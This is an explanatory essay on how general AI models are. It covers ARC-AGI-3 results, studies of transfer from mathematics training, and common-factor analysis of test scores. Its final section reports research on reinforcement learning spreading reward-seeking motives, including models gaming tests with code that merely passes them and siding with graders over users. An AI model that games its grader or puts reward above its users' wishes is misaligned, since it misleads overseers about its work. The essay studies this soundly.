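To compare models with people, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In Chollet's terms, it needed less experience than people did. But Chollet's formula also counts what a system contains before it starts, and Astra's training presumably included a huge amount of text about games, puzzles and programming.

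Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and Astra scored 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. In another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6 percent at the same setting. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent, respectively. The weights were the same, so changing the software around a model can change how general it appears. Some of the differences between models in the table may also come from their harnesses.

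When Astra could run code, it wrote a small set of programs to solve each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Today's large models clearly solve a very wide range of problems, but it's much less clear how much of that range comes from learned parts that serve many subjects. A model could also do well in many subjects because its training data covered them all, with each subject using mostly its own weights. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can retrain one with mathematics removed from its training data to see what else gets worse. The best available evidence comes from smaller, open models, which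 researchers can train further on one subject and test on others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. One version learned to imitate correct worked solutions by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right (reinforcement learning).

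The researchers then tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems, four other reasoning tests, and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions on how to format an answer. The other reasoning tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medicine (HeadQA). The table gives average scores in percent. The third column of scores leaves out ACPBench.

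| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Same, without ACPBench | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores they report average 51.0.)

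Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, and both seem to have improved reasoning in other subjects. But about two-thirds of the reinforcement learning model's gain on the other reasoning tests came from ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. Without ACPBench, imitation gave almost no gain outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning still gave nearly ten points. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while imitation lowered it to 21.9 percent.

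The starting model was probably better at planning than its score of 10.7 percent suggests. It was a base model, which had learned to continue text but had little training in answering questions in a required form. Practice at finishing a solution and stating a clear answer could have raised its planning score even if the practice problems were unrelated to planning. Trouble with giving answers could also explain some of the losses. After imitation, the score on HaluEval, a test about made-up facts, fell from 35.7 to 2.3 percent, which looks more like a failure to give usable answers than a loss of knowledge.

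Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transfer index = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere) / (relative gain in mathematics)

The index can be misleading. A rise from 10 to 20 percent counts as a relative gain of 100 percent, while a rise from 50 to 60 counts as only 20, so tests with very low starting scores dominate. ACPBench accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reinforcement learning model's relative gain on other reasoning. The index also divides by the mathematics gain, so a small gain in mathematics inflates it. A second imitation model, which copied shorter solutions, had the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5 compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning, mostly because its mathematics average improved the least, by less than five points.

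The researchers also compared more than 20 existing models, and those trained with reinforcement learning again transferred better than those trained by imitation. They attribute this to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own solutions, so it should change the model's output and internal activity less than copying another model does. By their measure, internal activity on mathematics changed by 8.5 units in the reinforcement learning model and 19.2 in the better imitation model. On the tests that need little reasoning, however, the two changed by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2 units, although the reinforcement learning model scored 53.2 percent and the imitation model 21.1. The amount of internal change, at least as they measured it, can't explain that difference in scores.

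A useful further control would have been to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems with random rewards, the equivalent of Caruana's shuffled labels. If the model had gained as much in science and programming, learning to solve the problems correctly would not have been the cause. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) cites studies in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning substantially even with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, especially in Qwen models.

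### Training on six subjects

Cheng and colleagues examined transfer in more directions. They collected problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, a model predicts what a program does without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 for each subject, on 3,000 problems each, and one more copy on all 18,000. They did this with models of 7 and 32 billion weights and found very similar patterns at both sizes.

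The model improved at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other subjects. It improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on problems of the same kind. The researchers attribute this difference to Qwen2.5's pretraining, which had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost anything could make that ability easier to use. Pretraining had included fewer logic puzzles, so the model had to learn that skill during reinforcement learning.

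If that is right, much of the apparent transfer between subjects happens without the model learning new content. Training on programming may improve mathematics because it teaches the model to work carefully through problems, while the mathematics comes from pretraining. Working carefully would still be a useful shared skill, but it would help mainly in subjects the model already knows. Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so they can't test this explanation directly. The logic and simulation tests were also among the hardest, and harder tests gained less from other subjects, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

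Another comparison gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning brings out existing ability. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 percent, it does much better on a single attempt, but it could already find the solution before training. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight model before reinforcement learning matched the trained one when each had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, where a solver combines clues about who lives in which house, the trained models kept an advantage. The trained 32-billion-weight model also kept its advantage on AIME, so whether the advantage disappears also depends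 on the size of the model.

The copy trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as the copy trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better, so sharing the weights caused little harm. But the mixed run trained for much longer, because it used the same number of problems from the target subject plus 15,000 from the others. A comparison with equal total training would show whether problems from other subjects help as much as the same amount of extra training on the target subject.

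Even within a subject, the choice of problems can change how well training transfers. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems in the training data, scores rose on all three mathematics tests, by 2.8 to 6.3 points. On HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, the score fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points on one test about tables and rose by 3.5 on a harder one.

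The researchers also trained models of both sizes on all of their roughly 92,000 problems and compared them with models that other groups had trained from the same starting weights. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL had trained mainly on mathematics, and General Reasoner on science and technical subjects. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for the models with 7 billion weights.

| Test | Six subjects | General Reasoner | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
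|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.3 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| Zebra puzzles | 39.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.8 | 39.6 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Mixed new questions (LiveBench) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 12.6 | 15.2 |

The model trained on six subjects had the best average over all 17 tests in the study. Its lead on zebra puzzles is very large, but its training included them. The last two rows are closer to a test of general problem solving because they lie outside all six training subjects. General Reasoner did slightly better on those. At 32 billion weights, however, the six-subject model was clearly ahead on LiveBench, with 34.3 percent against 28.8 for the next best, and level on IFEval. Training on more subjects therefore gave broad competence in those subjects, but the evidence that it helped in others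 is mixed.

Both studies used models that are small and weak by the standards of late 2026. The larger six-subject model solved only 7.6 percent of Cheng and colleagues' ARC-AGI problems. Frontier models may have learned more that transfers between subjects, or they may rely less on transfer because they have had so much training in each subject.

### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as Spearman noticed about people. Factor analysis is a way to measure this tendency. In its simplest form, it describes each score as:

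score = average for the test + loading × g + remainder

Each model has a single value of g, the common factor, and each test has a loading, which determines how strongly its scores rise with g. The remainder is the part of a score that g doesn't explain. The method chooses the values of g and the loadings to account for as much of the correlation between tests as possible.

*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong common factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. The research group Epoch AI found a similar common component using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. A second, weaker component distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but less good at vision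 and mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because this profile was so typical of Anthropic's models.

The common factor g describes differences between models, and it can appear even when separate parts handle each task. Finding it does not by itself show that a model contains one part that solves all kinds of problem. Suppose four companies each build three programs, one to translate, one to play chess and one to predict protein shapes, and the programs share no weights. Companies with more money build larger programs of all three kinds, and larger programs do better. Companies that score well on one task will then tend to score well on the other two, so the scores will have a common factor.

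| Company | Translation | Chess | Proteins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest budget) | 40 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| D (largest budget) | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

Scores on translation and chess correlate at 0.67, and scores on proteins correlate at 0.91 with both. The average score on each test is 50, and the squared differences from 50 add up to 1,700 over the 12 scores. If we replace each score with its company's average, the squared differences add up to 1,500. A single number per company therefore accounts for 88 percent of the variation, and no other single factor could account for more. The common factor is the company's budget, but anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that each company had one general ability.

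Real models differ in size, training data and cost in much the same way. Tests can also overlap. If two 100-question tests share 40 questions, their scores will correlate at 0.4 even if knowing one answer never helps with another. Questions that rely on the same facts or answer format have a similar effect. One ability can also support another without using the same parts of the model. A model that is good at programming can write a program to get through a maze, as Astra did, so its maze scores will rise with its programming scores.

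Researchers can reduce the effect of size by comparing models of the same size that started from the same weights. The four models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison meet both conditions, and their scores on MATH500 and HumanEval correlate at −0.21. SimpleRL was the best of the four at mathematics and the worst at programming. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, and their developers had trained them on different subjects. The same comparison with hundreds of models would be informative.

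A strong common factor can also hide large differences. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. And factor analysis can miss a shared mechanism. If every model had an equally good mechanism for looking things up, it would cause no differences between models, so it would contribute nothing to g, even if many subjects depended on it.

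### When training spreads a motive

Most research on transfer has been about skills, but reinforcement learning on many subjects can also spread a motive, such as wanting to please the grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will get a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-hacking model gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, whether or not it thinks about reward. Suppose a model could cheat on a programming task by writing code that merely passes the tests. If it refrains only because it expects a grader to notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it.

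Training can make such a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so the change in how common the trait is, ΔT, is:

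ΔT = average of (ω × s) − average of s = covariance of ω and s

For example, suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers are better, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The share that mention the grader rises from 50 to 60 percent (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). It would rise just as much if mentioning the grader had no effect on the quality of the answers and only occurred alongside something that did. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

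The first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common during training, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, even though the reward rule was the same in every case.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. The prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. To measure how far the model followed hints, the researchers gave it 512 questions with wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer with how often it chose the same answer when the hint suggested another. The Price equation closely accounted for the changes in this measure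 during training.

That agreement is to be expected, because the equation follows from the definitions. For a fixed trait, only sampling errors can make it fail. The experiment does show that researchers can estimate the terms well enough to track a trait in a real, though very small, language model. But ω is known only after each training step, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Predicting which traits will spread requires a theory of what determines ω.

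*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that splits the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. The theory predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is one of these, because every reinforcement learning environment has a reward.

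*Physics of RL*, an earlier post that van der Weij gave feedback on, gives a simpler explanation of why variety might have this effect. Each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to that environment, and training reinforces whichever earns more reward. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start or if the model improves at it faster. With many environments, practicing reward-seeking in one can also help in the others.

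Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 attempts. If they are all in one environment, the model can practice a specific skill and a general strategy up to 1,000 times each. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practice each specific skill at most ten times, but the general strategy can still benefit from all 1,000 attempts if practice carries over fully between environments. If only a tenth of the practice carries over, the strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109 attempts, more than ten times as many as any specific skill. If none carries over, variety gives the strategy no advantage.

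In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills. With enough variety, it became dominant even when it was very rare at first. The post calls some of the simulations' assumptions unrealistic. One is that improving at a task without thinking about reward never helps a model do the task while thinking about reward, though in practice the two would surely overlap.

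Commenters raised two further objections. The first is that reward-seeking may be a disadvantage, since a model that thinks about its grader still needs the skill to do the task, and could have put that effort into the skill instead. The second is that reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. Arithmetic and careful reasoning carry over too, so variety should favour them for the same reason. Under the theory, varied training need not produce a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues, on the related question of motives, that reward-seekers are only one of several kinds of system that training might favour.

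Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach them that their grader and some other authority, such as their users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had different training, so both results could be right. Neither experiment tested the prediction about variety, which would require varying the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed.

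Good behaviour may carry over between subjects in the same way. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction, using realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. The models did better than a baseline with the same amount of computing on most of the more than 50 other benchmarks. Extra training can't explain the improvement, so the content of the training must have mattered. But a model that had learned what graders reward might also do well on many of these benchmarks, so we can't tell from the scores alone which motive has spread.
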